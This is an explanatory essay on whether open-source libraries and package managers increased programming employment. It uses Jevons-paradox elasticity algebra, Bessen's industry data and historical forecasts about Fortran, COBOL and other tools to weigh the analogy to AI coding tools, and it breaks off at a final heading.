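# Did open-source libraries and package managers create more programming jobs, and does the precedent hold for AI?

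## What is the argument from libraries to AI, and who makes it?

A software library is ready-made code that a programmer calls from a new program instead of writing it again. Many libraries are open source, so anyone may use, change and share the code under its licence. Large public collections of such code have existed since the 1990s, and the number of people who make software for a living has grown over the same decades. Many in the industry see this as a precedent for artificial intelligence. They argue that the profession grew even though libraries took over much of the work programmers used to do by hand, so AI that writes code should make it grow further.

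### What one install command does

Suppose a developer is building a hotel's booking page and needs a date picker, the small calendar that opens when a visitor clicks on a date field. Writing one from scratch is more work than it looks. Dates bring in time zones and daylight saving, as Raphaelson (2026) points out in *What's a Package Manager?*, and the calendar should also work in several languages and for people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse. So the developer looks for one that somebody else has written and finds react-datepicker, which already covers the languages and the keys. The installation instruction on npm's page *A simple and reusable Datepicker component for React (Demo)* is one line long:

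`npm install react-datepicker --save`

A package is a library bundled with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs, though programmers often use "library" and "package" interchangeably. A program called a package manager fetches packages from a package registry, which is a public online collection. For JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, the manager and the registry are both called npm. Python programmers use a manager called pip and a registry called PyPI. The manager checks whether the developer's machine already has a package and, if not, requests it from the registry by name and version, as npm's *registry* page describes.

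npm then downloads the date picker's dependencies, the packages it needs in order to run. These usually have dependencies of their own, which npm downloads too. Version 8.3.0 of the date picker needs three other packages, according to Ecosyste.ms' *react-datepicker*: date-fns, which does calendar arithmetic and supplies month names in other languages; clsx, a tiny helper for styling; and a Floating UI package, which places the pop-up next to the field. The developer separately installs React, the larger library the date picker is built on, and PropTypes, a small package that checks the data passed to a React component, and the booking page then has a calendar that nobody at the hotel wrote.

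The hotel also inherits later changes to the package. Version 2.0.0 replaced Moment.js, an older date library, with date-fns to make the package smaller, and every project that installed the update got the new dependency too.

### Labour in the place of coal

People who expect AI to create programming jobs usually cite the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 (the date PPC Land gives in *Why AI might create more marketing jobs not fewer*) that Britain's coal consumption had risen steeply even though its steam engines were burning less coal for each unit of work. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, gives the usual explanation that efficiency made coal cheaper to use, people found more uses for it, and the new uses outweighed the saving. Rutt applies the same logic to AI and calls the expectation that firms will need fewer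 programmers "almost certainly wrong".

When the idea is applied to software jobs, programmers' labour takes the place of coal. A library or an AI model is the better engine, which needs less labour for each program, and the finished software is the work the engine does. The paradox holds only if total hours of programming rise. The amount of software could grow while those hours fall, just as better engines could do more work on less coal.

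Hours of programming work won't necessarily rise. In *Programming Deflation*, Kent Beck, a programmer known for the development method extreme programming, describes two opposing economic effects. Substitution reduces the number of programmers because machines replace their labour, while the Jevons effect increases it because cheaper programs are worth writing in more cases. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

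### The argument step by step

Few people write the argument from libraries out in full. Put together from its various versions, it goes like this:

1. Libraries cut the labour that each program takes.
2. Software therefore became cheaper.
3. Demand for software grew by more than the saving in labour.
4. Employers therefore hired more programmers.
5. AI that writes code is another tool of the same kind, so it will have the same effect.

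Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. An example from Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create Django, a widely used open-source framework for building websites, helps show how much must be true for the premise to hold, though he didn't intend it that way. On The Pragmatic Engineer Podcast's *AI tools for software engineers, but without the hype* (2024), he imagined a company that never built its own customer database because the job would have taken 20 people six months. In his example, five people using AI can do it in two months, so the company goes ahead, and five programmers have work that did not exist before.

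In this illustration, the old project takes 120 person-months and the new one takes 10. For a company that would never have bought the software at the old price, all 10 are new work. A company that would have paid for the full 120 now needs 110 fewer. Eleven new customers offset the work lost from one old customer who wants the same software as before, and only the twelfth adds to employment. Hardly anyone disputes that cheap software attracts new buyers, but employment grows only if there are enough of them or if the old buyers want much more than they did.

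The fifth premise differs from the others because someone could accept everything about libraries and still doubt that AI resembles them. For instance, a critic writing as davidsj objects in *Jevons Inversion* that the Jevons paradox, as people usually apply it, assumes "the same people do the work".

### Who makes the argument, and about which tools

Willison has made both halves of the case. On libraries, he says in *Gergely Orosz's edited clip of me talking about Open Source* (2024) that open source is the biggest improvement in developer productivity of his career. He recalls that when he was a student, everyone worried about why programmers kept writing the same software over and over. People expected the answer to be object-oriented programming, a way of organising code into units that other code can extend. He thinks a community that released documented, installable code solved the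 problem instead. He says software now costs a fraction of what it did 20 years ago, "purely thanks to open source". These remarks cover the first two premises but don't address jobs.

His view on jobs starts from AI. In July 2024 he suggested, in *Jevons paradox*, that a lower price for code might raise demand for custom software enough to raise demand for engineers too. He had only just come across the term and quoted Wikipedia's definition. Two months later, in *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast* (2024), he did not think the jobs would disappear, but added that he was no economist and that six-figure salaries might be finished. In the Pragmatic Engineer interview he discusses both the savings from npm and pip and the growth in jobs, some twenty minutes apart. He presents the savings as history and the job growth as the demand curve he would "like to see", and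 doesn't offer the first as proof of the second.

In January 2026, Willison (2026) forecast in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that within three years it would be clear whether the paradox had saved software engineers' careers. By then he was writing about coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. He thought either programmers would have to learn to live on a tenth of their incomes, or demand for custom software would go up tenfold and their skills would become more valuable. He hoped for the second and felt that events were going that way so far. People who cite Willison as having already answered the question claim more than he did.

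Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud software company Box, is more confident and covers far more than programming. Levie (2025), in *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, bases his argument on the spread of computers, from hundreds of mainframes in their early years to tens of thousands of minicomputers and millions of personal computers. Accounting software that only very large firms could afford in the 1970s was used in barbershops by the 2000s. He argues that AI agents will make contract work, research and coding similarly widespread, because most small firms never start the projects they would benefit from. He expects people to keep their jobs because agents need management, oversight and a lot of context.

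Levie's essay doesn't mention libraries or give figures on programmers. His evidence on employment is about marketing. He estimates that the US had a few hundred thousand marketing jobs in the 1970s and has a few million today, based on a rough calculation that he credits to an AI. He closes by predicting that most AI tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) will be used for work that nobody does today, which could come true even if the number of programmers falls.

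Three days after Levie published, the software engineer Addy Osmani expanded on his argument. In *The Efficiency Paradox*, Osmani (2025) reviews earlier programming tools: high-level languages, which let people write something closer to ordinary notation than to machine instructions; frameworks, which supply the basic structure of an application; and cloud platforms, which rent out computers by the hour. Frameworks are closely related to libraries, so he comes nearer to the precedent than Levie does, though his list does not include package registries. Each new layer "was supposed to mean we'd need fewer developers", he writes, and "each one instead enabled us to build more software". This answers a prediction about the number of developers with a claim about the amount of software, and both could be true. On headcount itself, Osmani claims only that teams which adopt AI tools "don't always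 shrink".

*The Future of Development Environments with AI Foundation Models* (Hu, Kula and Treude, 2025) makes the argument from libraries to AI most clearly. It reports on Shonan Meeting 222, where thirty-three specialists in software engineering, AI and human-computer interaction met in Japan in October 2025. A working group of nine discussed the claim that AI will replace all software engineers. The group wrote that people had predicted the same of compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), open-source libraries and integrated development environments (applications in which programmers write and test code), but that each tool let engineers build larger systems. Its fullest example is the compiler, which it says left teams the same size but made them more capable, and so increased the demand for software. The group then says that "similar observations" apply to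 open-source software and the other tools.

The group cites no employment figures and names nobody who predicted that libraries would end the profession. Its argument is the considered opinion of nine people who know the field well, and should be weighed as such. Another group at the meeting, asked to imagine 2050 freely, thought along different lines and described a world where there is no longer any difference between making software and using it.

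The economist James Bessen uses data to make the argument. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, lists open-source software among the many things that have raised developers' productivity over the decades, along with structured coding, automated testing and cloud computing. He distinguishes three quantities that the other writers tend to conflate: how much software the industry produces, how much each developer produces, and how many developers there are. If total output grows faster than output per developer, the number of developers has to rise, and in the United States it has. However, Bessen doesn't try to measure how much open source contributed.

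Some people compare AI with open source without drawing a conclusion about employment. An essay that Willison (2026) quotes says that language models will let small teams compete with big companies, as open-source software did in the 1990s. That might well be true even if the number of programming jobs fell.

Some of those who make this argument have an interest in believing it. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells a platform for software teams, announced job cuts and declared in the same announcement that demand for software would expand as the cost of producing it collapsed. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “jevons-paradox”*, shared the hope but told readers to take the claim with "a big grain of salt", because a company that depends on selling seats to developers has every reason to believe there will be more of them. Levie, who sells software to businesses, and Willison and Osmani, whose own profession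 is at stake, have a similar but weaker interest.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

People who say libraries created programming jobs may mean any of three things, and they often treat support for one as support for another.

The claim that programmers **made more software** is the easiest to establish. It can be tested with counts of applications or packages, or with the value of software output adjusted for falling prices. Levie's example of computers and Osmani's example of ambitious applications are evidence for this claim.

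Finding out whether employers paid more people to make software requires employment surveys and payroll data that cover a long enough period and use job titles whose meaning stays the same. Following a single title can mislead. Bessen notes that the US occupation "computer programmer" has been shrinking for decades while the number of software developers has grown, so the older title alone would suggest that the profession was in decline.

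It is much harder to show that **libraries were the reason**, because that is a claim about what would have happened without them. The web, the smartphone and cheap computing arrived in the same decades and also gave employers reasons to hire programmers. Suppose the number of programmers doubled while libraries spread. Without libraries, it might have tripled because every firm would still have needed people to write its own date pickers, or it might have stayed flat because most of the software would have cost too much to build. Libraries would have reduced the number of jobs in the first case and increased it in the second, yet the observed total would be the same. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing firms, regions or countries that were otherwise alike but took up open source at different times or to different degrees.

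The inference to AI depends mostly on this last claim. If cheaper programming caused the hiring, there is some reason to expect more hiring when programming gets cheaper again. But if smartphones caused it, and libraries held it back a little, the same employment record would be a reason to worry.

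## When does cheaper software mean more programmers?

Suppose that programming gets cheaper and nothing else changes, so incomes stay the same and no new device like the smartphone appears. We can then calculate, with a few lines of algebra, how much more software people would have to want before employers hired more programmers.

### From productivity to jobs

Write Y for the amount of software produced in a year, A for the amount each programmer produces, and L for the number of programmers. Then, by definition:

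L = Y / A

If output per programmer (A) doubles and total software output (Y) stays the same, half the programmers can do all the work. If both double, the number of programmers doesn't change.

If programmers' pay is the only cost of making software and competition forces sellers to pass on every saving, the price of software equals the wage divided by productivity, A. Doubling productivity therefore halves the price if the wage stays the same.

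The last ingredient is the price elasticity of demand, written e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, Y grows in line with A^e. Dividing by A gives:

L varies as A^(e − 1)

Jobs grow with productivity only if e is greater than 1. Bessen (2018) derives the same condition in *AI and Jobs*, where a one percent rise in productivity changes employment by e − 1 percent.

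A 50% productivity gain cuts the price of software by a third. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 1.5, buyers want 84% more software and programmer employment rises by about 22%. If e is 0.5, they want only 22% more and employment falls by about 18%.

The threshold is 1 because, at that elasticity, the extra quantity sold offsets the lower price and total spending on software stays the same. When wages are the only cost, all of that spending goes to programmers, so it pays for the same number of them. Employment grows only if buyers spend more on software in total, which is a stronger requirement than buying more of it.

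The computer scientist Cal Newport describes a common fear that if one programmer can do the work of five, companies will fire 80% of their programmers. The formula gives that result when e is 0, meaning that nobody wants more software however cheap it gets. When e is 1, employment stays the same, and when e is 1.5, it more than doubles.

The formula uses the elasticity of the whole market. A single company that cuts its prices can grow by taking customers from a rival, whose programmers then have less to do. For this reason, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) warns that results for individual firms may not hold for the market. The paper distinguishes the labour a firm needs for extra output from the labour it saves on existing tasks.

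### When only part of the saving reaches the buyer

Software companies pay for servers, offices, sales staff and customer support as well as programmers. If programmers' pay makes up 60% of a company's costs, a 1% gain in their productivity lowers those costs by only about 0.6%. A company with few competitors may also keep some of the saving as profit. The share of the saving that reaches buyers through lower prices is called the pass-through.

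Multiply labour's share of the cost by the pass-through and call the result t. The price now falls in line with A^t instead of A, and the formula becomes:

L varies as A^(te − 1)

Employment therefore grows only if e is greater than 1/t. If pay is 60% of the cost and sellers pass on five-sixths of what they save, t is 0.5 and the elasticity has to exceed 2. (Holding t constant is a simplification, because pay may become a smaller part of the cost as productivity rises.)

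Here is the 50% productivity gain again, with the third case added:

| t | e | Price | Software bought | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −33% | +84% | +22% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −18% | +36% | −10% |

The top and bottom rows have the same elasticity, but jobs rise in the top row and fall in the bottom row. They fall because too little of the saving reaches buyers.

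Companies write a lot of software for their own use, so it never has a price. The company that employs the programmers gets the saving directly, and the same programmers stay busy only if its managers approve enough extra projects. The gain can also be held up during development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find that productivity gains from AI coding tools only partly turn into more software.

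Tools that cost money also lower t. Suppose a program used to take $100 of programmers' time and now takes $50 of their time plus $30 of AI. Output per programmer has doubled, but the program is only 20% cheaper. That makes t about 0.32 even if buyers get the whole saving, so the elasticity of demand must be above 3.1 to keep employment from falling. Nobody pays a licence fee for an ordinary open-source library, so in this respect it is easier to argue that libraries created programming jobs than that AI will.

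Whether cheaper software means more programmers also depends on how easily employers can replace people with technology. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) includes this in its Jevons condition, under which an occupation grows if demand for its work responds strongly to price and technology can't easily replace its labour. The elasticity of substitution measures this ease of replacement, and the essay works through a low value of 0.5 and a high value of 5. In the textbook case, where the technology gets cheaper and competition passes the saving on, employment rises if the elasticity of demand is larger than the elasticity of substitution. Even a fairly weak response from buyers would be enough at 0.5, but it is hard to imagine one strong enough at 5. If making software takes no human labour, more demand for it creates no programming jobs.

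### More code is not a Jevons effect

The Jevons paradox, applied to software jobs, concerns the hours spent programming rather than the amount of software produced. People get more software in all three rows of the table, but fewer people make it in two of them.

Counts of code, apps or packages therefore can't show whether cheaper software creates programming jobs. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) accepts that cheaper code means more software but still expects fewer developers. He thinks that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers, and that one freelancer now does the work of several. This amounts to saying that te is below 1, but he doesn't measure it. More convincingly, he expects the largest wave of new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never had developers and never will. Their programs would show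 up in any count of new software without creating work for programmers.

Sales of copies can also be confused with demand for development. If an accounting app halves its subscription price and triples its customers, it still has to be written only once. Y in the formula therefore has to mean development work, such as new programs and features, and e has to describe how demand for that work responds to its cost. A study of how many more subscriptions a discount sells would not measure e.

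### Why demand stops responding

So far we have treated e as fixed. Bessen's historical work suggests that e falls as a good gets cheaper, and that an industry that gains jobs from automation can therefore start to lose them.

Bessen's model starts from the different uses people have for a good. In the early 19th century, he writes, the average American adult had one set of clothing. People will pay a high price for the cloth for a first set, less for a second, and less still for curtains. They buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it for few uses, so a price cut adds many new ones relative to what they already buy. Once they have plenty of clothing and curtains, another cut adds little.

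In an invented example, 100 firms each have one possible software project. The projects' values range evenly from nothing to $100,000, and the only cost is programmers, who earn $100,000 a year. When a project costs $80,000, 20 firms go ahead and employ 16 programmers in total. At $50,000, 50 firms go ahead and employ 25. At $20,000, 80 firms go ahead but employ only 16, and at $10,000, 90 firms employ nine. Employment rises and then falls, although only productivity has changed. The elasticity of demand is 4 at $80,000, 1 at $50,000 and 0.25 at $20,000.

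The example also shows the risk of applying an elasticity measured for a small change to a big one. A fourfold productivity gain in the example leaves the number of jobs unchanged. Someone who measured the elasticity of 4 at $80,000 and assumed it was constant would have predicted 64 times as many jobs.

Bessen proves that the pattern also holds for several common distributions in which the values aren't spread evenly, including the normal and the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the values follows a bell curve). For each of these, the elasticity is greater than 1 above some price and less than 1 below it. An industry that starts above that price and keeps getting more productive will first add workers and later shed them, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

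Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, tested whether real industries behave like this, using long-run American data on cotton cloth (including synthetic fibres from 1930), steel and motor vehicles. He measured consumption per person in yards, tons and vehicles, and fitted a lognormal demand curve to each, with output per worker-hour as the only explanatory variable. He stopped the cloth series in 1995 and the steel series in 1982 because, after those dates, much of the cloth and steel Americans used came in imported clothing and machinery, which his figures missed.

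| Industry | Years fitted | Productivity growth per year | Elasticity at start | Elasticity at end | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and synthetic cloth | 1820–1995 | 2.9% | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.993 |
| Steel | 1860–1982 | 2.4% | 3.49 | 0.16 | 0.982 |
| Motor vehicles | 1910–2007 | 1.4% | 6.77 | 0.15 | 0.984 |

(R² is the share of the variation in consumption that the curve accounts for. The starting elasticity for cloth is an estimate for 1810.)

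During the 19th century, output per hour in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed far more workers. American mills still had over 300,000 production workers weaving cotton and synthetic cloth in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Steel went from over 500,000 production workers to 100,000 in the same period. Employment in car making also rose and then fell, peaking nearly a century after textiles.

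Trade explains some of the decline. Bessen calculates that productivity growing faster than demand accounts for 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and for 80% of those lost in steel. The share is only about a third for textile jobs lost after 1995. By then the American clothing industry, which bought the cloth, was collapsing under foreign competition.

The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it is weaker evidence than the last column of the table suggests. Productivity and consumption both moved fairly smoothly over a century or more, and many smooth curves would fit them. Bessen ran a simpler version of his regressions twice, once with productivity and once with only the calendar year and its square. The two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.97 for cloth and 0.99 for steel. He takes this as reassurance that booms in demand, which might affect productivity,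 haven't distorted the predictions. But it also means that the effect of productivity is hard to separate, in these data, from the effect of anything else that changed steadily over the same years.

He also checked whether productivity gains reached the buyer. In textiles, output per hour and the ratio of wages to prices had a correlation of 0.98. In steel they moved together just as closely until 1974, when energy and materials became a much larger part of the cost and the link weakened, which means t fell. He had no comparable price series for vehicles.

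If demand decides the outcome, the same technology should have different effects in different markets. Bessen tested this with survey data on computer use in 227 American industries from 1984 to 2007, assuming that people already had most of the manufactured goods they wanted. In his basic estimate, computer use was associated with about 3% a year slower growth in hours worked in manufacturing and about 1% a year faster growth elsewhere. The difference between the sectors was statistically significant in three of his four versions of the test. Outside manufacturing, computer use was associated with faster growth in three of the four versions, but only one of those three results was statistically significant. The other version, which allowed for lasting differences between industries, showed slower growth, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

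*Automation and Jobs* (2019) concludes that today's technologies may make some industries shrink and others grow. For programmers, the question is how elastic demand for software still is, and how far AI will reduce that elasticity. Bessen says rapid technical change creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but also makes demand stop being elastic sooner. This is one reason he limited his 2018 analysis of AI to the next 10 or 20 years.

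### What is known about software

We found no direct estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software, though older studies of software pricing or company IT budgets may contain something close. Recent writers treat it as unknown. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how cheaper development could make new applications worth building, but calls it an empirical question whether demand will grow by more than costs fall.

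The problem extends beyond software. Silicon Canals points out that economists have detailed price elasticities for groceries but not for most kinds of job. The economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect such data across the economy, according to AllMind's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Elasticities are easier to measure for groceries because supermarkets sell identical tins at prices that change every week. Software projects are nearly all different, many have no price, and those that companies reject as too expensive usually leave no record.

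The closest thing to an estimate of e is indirect. Bessen observes that American software output has grown faster than output per developer, and infers that demand for software is elastic. But he credits new and better products as well as lower prices, so his result is not a value for e.

Figures on AI use don't fill the gap either. Dubach (2026) reports in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, and that token prices across the market have fallen about as fast as volume has grown. If price were the only influence on demand, the elasticity for tokens would be near 1. But people use tokens for far more than programming. Tokens are also an input to software, as programmers' hours are, so demand for tokens could soar because they are replacing those hours.

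Without an estimate, people rely on their sense of how much software the world still lacks. Fortune (2026) frames the issue for office work in general as whether cheaper services will bring out unmet demand or AI will do the same work with fewer people. It adds that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that bookkeeping jobs disappeared even though the accounting industry grew. Nearly everyone who has worked in a company can name software it needs and doesn't have, which suggests that demand is still some way from saturation but doesn't show that e exceeds 1/t.

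### New products and rising incomes

One objection is that this algebra omits reasons for buying more software that have nothing to do with the cost of programming. People buy more software today than in 1995 partly because they have smartphones and partly because they are richer.

Let z be the yearly growth in demand that would happen even if the price of software stayed the same. If yearly changes are modest, employment grows by about (te − 1) times the growth rate of productivity, plus z. An industry can therefore add jobs even when te is below 1, as long as z is large enough to outweigh the labour saved.

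This makes past growth much harder to interpret. The same statistics could mean that productivity gains created jobs or that they held employment back. Suppose t is 1, productivity rises by 5% a year and software output by 8%, so employment rises by about 3%. If lower prices explain all the growth in output, e is 1.6 and productivity created every one of the new jobs. But if smartphones and rising incomes would have added 4% a year anyway, lower prices explain only the other 4%, and e is 0.8. Employment would then have grown by 4% a year without the productivity gains, instead of about 3%.

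Bessen doubts that income was the main force in his three industries, because prices changed so much more. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the real price of cloth fell by a factor of about a thousand. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, he argues that such price falls can explain the growth in demand without any independent change in what people wanted. But his method can't fully separate the effects of income and price, because his main estimates use the price relative to wages, so a pay rise and a price cut have the same effect. He tested for a separate income effect and found no statistically significant one, but the estimates are imprecise. Imas gives income more weight. The newsletter abvx reports that he cites research in which rising incomes drive most of the long-run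 movement of work between sectors.

New products are harder to account for, because some of them would not exist without cheaper programming. The customer database that Willison's imaginary company could never afford was always on the demand curve, since the company would have bought it at a lower price. But no discount on programming would have produced a ride-hailing app before people carried phones that could track their location. Many products needed both those phones and free libraries that let a small team build them. Cheaper programming helped create the jobs those products brought, and an estimate based only on prices would miss that contribution. This strengthens the argument from libraries, because a narrow measure of e could come out below 1 even if better tools had increased employment overall by making new products possible.

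The two explanations for that 3% growth also lead to very different forecasts for AI. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 5% to 25% a year. If e is 1.6 and lower prices caused all of the growth, employment growth rises from 3% to about 15% a year. If e is 0.8 and outside demand keeps adding its 4% a year, employment starts to shrink by about 1% a year.

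## Did earlier programming tools replace programmers, as predicted?

Because the elasticity of demand for software is unknown, people who expect AI to create programming jobs often argue from history. Programmers had been getting better tools for decades before package registries existed, and they did not disappear. But several of the best-known forecasts about those tools predicted smaller changes than the end of programmers, and some came true. This contradicts the usual account, which Hu and colleagues repeat, that each new tool brought a forecast that programmers would disappear and that each forecast was wrong.

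### Fortran and the price of code

John Backus later recalled that programmers at a typical computing centre in 1954 cost at least as much as the computer. That year he and his team at IBM began work on Fortran, a language close to ordinary algebra, and its compiler for the IBM 704 computer. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) wrote that they aimed to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

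The team that built Fortran described one job in which a programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and then wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The team admitted that a single example chosen by a system's builders is seldom a good measure of it.

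Better evidence came a year later. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports that the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its costs, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as without it. By then, the Fortran compiler was producing more than half of the instructions for the machines at about sixty sites.

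A saving that large would have reduced programming jobs unless demand was very elastic. Preparing the program made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving a typical scientific problem, so cutting that part to a quarter halves the total. If programmers' hours per problem also fell to a quarter, customers had to bring four times as many problems to keep programmers' total hours the same. For a price cut of one half to increase demand that much, the elasticity had to be 2.

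Programmers did take on some new problems. Backus mentions programs for playing chess and proving geometry theorems, and reports that some of the people writing them thought the task would be "virtually impossible" in machine code. Employment in computer occupations more than quadrupled during the 1960s, but computers were also becoming cheaper and far more common, so we can't tell from the total how much of the growth came from compilers.

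The Fortran team correctly predicted cheaper code, but they didn't predict fewer programmers. Some of the worst forecasts of the period came from people who doubted that the tools would work at all. In a speech quoted in Planet Mainframe's *Inventor, Mother, Creator*, Grace Hopper, who built an early compiler for business programs, remembered the computing establishment telling her that "a computer could not write a program".

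### Programs for managers, and programs off the shelf

COBOL, a business language from 1959 and 1960, used statements that looked like English. According to Shneiderman's *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985), its designers seem mainly to have hoped that managers would be able to read programs, although COBOL has a reputation as an attempt to let managers write their own. He adds that plain English helped managers less than the designers had hoped, because a program's meaning is at least as hard to follow as its wording. He credits COBOL with hugely expanding business computing and creating a large community of programmers. This is the judgement of a computer scientist who interviewed his colleagues, and he gives no employment figures.

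Packaged software is closer to a library, because the buyer gets code that somebody has already written. In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986) argued that software costs a lot to develop but hardly anything to copy, so if n customers use the same program, its developers are in effect n times as productive. In the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that companies would not use standard packages for payroll or stock control because they thought their needs were too particular. By the 1980s they were buying them in large numbers. Brooks thought this was because computers had become much cheaper, while the packages and the companies' needs had stayed much the same. A company that had paid $2 million for a computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not, and changed its payroll procedure to fit the package.

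The second buyer would never have hired a programmer to write a payroll system, so that sale replaced no one. Packages did reduce programming work in firms that used to write their own software. Spreadsheets also reduced it. Brooks notes that office staff routinely used them for many jobs that would once have required custom COBOL programs.

In 1982 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, which promoted fourth-generation languages. In these languages, a user describes the result they want, such as a sales report, and the system works out the steps. The preface, which Willison quoted in July 2025, starts from a shortage of programmers, although the title sounds like a forecast of unemployment. Computers were getting cheaper so fast that the number of programmers per computer was falling, and Martin concluded that most computers would have to work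 at least partly without programmers. He was right about that. Four years later, Brooks wrote that many people used their own computers every day without ever programming them.

Programmers were in short supply in the 1970s and early 1980s. EDP Analyzer's *The Challenge of "Increased Productivity"* (1981) described data-processing departments with a growing workload and too few qualified developers. *98% of Developers can't program a computer* (2026) describes the "application backlog" of the 1970s, when programmers couldn't keep up with what their companies wanted. A firm with a backlog can give its programmers other work when a tool saves them time, which makes job losses much less likely.

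The new languages did not make programmers redundant. Nichols, then at IBM, wrote in *The Demand For Human Resources and Skills in the 1990s* that demand for computing professionals was still strong and rising in the early 1990s.

One forecast from these years does match the usual story that programming tools were expected to replace programmers. Two men in Somerset had written a program called The Last One, which produced working Basic code from a description of what the user wanted. In an article also titled *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) told readers of *Personal Computer World* that it could become the last program a human ever wrote.

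### The government's forecast for 1980

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics made a more careful attempt. Its staff interviewed officials at seven computer manufacturers, collected information from 132 sites that used computers, and projected employment in five occupations. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974), in *Computer Manpower Outlook*, arrived at these figures:

| Occupation | 1970 | Projected for 1980 | Change |
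|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repairers | 36,000 | 72,600 | +102% |
| Computer operators | 150,000 | 275,000 | +83% |
| Systems analysts | 102,700 | 165,000 | +61% |
| Programmers | 176,500 | 250,000 | +42% |
| Keypunch operators | 300,000 | 235,000 | −22% |
| All five | 765,200 | 997,600 | +30% |

They did expect better tools to reduce the need for programmers. Easier languages would let other staff use the computer directly, and packaged programs would spread to more tasks. But they thought this would only slow the growth in programming jobs. New computers and new uses would add work, especially for the systems programmers who wrote the complex software that ran the machine and linked other programs together. One manufacturer expected that software able to write simpler software would hold the number of programmers steady, while another thought companies would still need programmers to design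 the overall system.

It is hard to say how close the figure of 250,000 came. *How many programmers are there?*, a post on a website about the history of programming, explains that the Bureau began tracking programmers only in 1972 and changed its categories in 1983 and 2000. A count of job titles would also have found no programmers at some of the small sites in the Bureau's own survey, where the manager did all the programming. The shortage that employers reported in 1981 suggests that tools had not made programmers redundant, but it doesn't show whether their number had grown by 42%.

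### The job that did go

Keypunch operators typed data from paper forms onto punched cards for the computer to read. In 1970 they were the largest computer occupation, with about two in five computer workers. After terminals arrived, workers such as airline ticket agents could enter each sale themselves.

The Bureau's staff had already seen some sites cut keypunch jobs. Of the 21 sites with terminals, seven had cut keypunch operators, five reported no change, one had added data-entry staff because its terminal was slower than the old equipment, and eight gave no information. Five sites had machines that could read printed characters, and three of those had fewer keypunch operators as a result. One had moved 90% of its data entry off punched cards and key-to-tape machines and cut its keypunch staff by 20%.

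Critchlow and colleagues expected the volume of data to grow a lot over the same decade in which these jobs declined. Output in this computer occupation could therefore rise while employment fell, and some of the work went to people in other jobs who did it while serving customers. The decline didn't have to involve mass layoffs either. About 175,000 operators were projected to leave the workforce by 1980 while only 65,000 jobs disappeared, so employers would still have about 110,000 vacancies to fill.

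### Why programming was harder to automate

Brooks offers a reason why programmers fared better than keypunch operators. He divides the difficulty of making software into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty lies in working out what the program should do, designing it, and testing whether the design is right. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools of the day, such as having to write every machine instruction by hand. (Brooks uses "accidental" in Aristotle's sense, not to mean "by mistake".) On the hotel's booking page, the essential difficulty is deciding what happens when a guest shortens a stay that was sold at a weekly discount, and the accidental difficulty is getting that rule into correct JavaScript.

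If a share *a* of the work is accidental and a tool removes all of it, programmers become 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. A tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the work is accidental, and Brooks didn't think the share was close to that by 1986. High-level languages such as Fortran had already removed much of the accidental work, and he reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain.

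A program might take 100 hours to write in machine code and 20 in a high-level language. If 12 of those 20 hours are essential work, a tool that eliminated the other eight would make programmers only about 1.7 times as productive. Brooks therefore expected later tools to leave most of the work in place. He expected the same of the AI of his day because he thought the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". The programmer Jason Gorman made a similar argument about language models in a piece that Willison quoted in December 2025.

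Brooks never measured the split and presents it as his belief. Libraries are an important exception to his argument because, unlike compilers, they include design work that the programmer would otherwise do. The date picker's author has already decided how it should handle keyboards and languages, so the hotel's developer skips essential work as well as typing. Brooks saw this and called buying software instead of building it the most radical solution.

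Brooks's account implies that programmers kept their jobs because, after the first big gains, new tools didn't save enough labour to threaten many of them. In the Jevons explanation, they kept their jobs because demand for software outgrew the saving in labour. Both may be partly true, but they give different reasons to be calm about AI. If programmers were safe because no tool could settle requirements, design a system and test it, they become less safe as AI gets better at those tasks, and their jobs would then depend on demand for software growing faster than AI saves labour.

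### What a run of failed forecasts is worth

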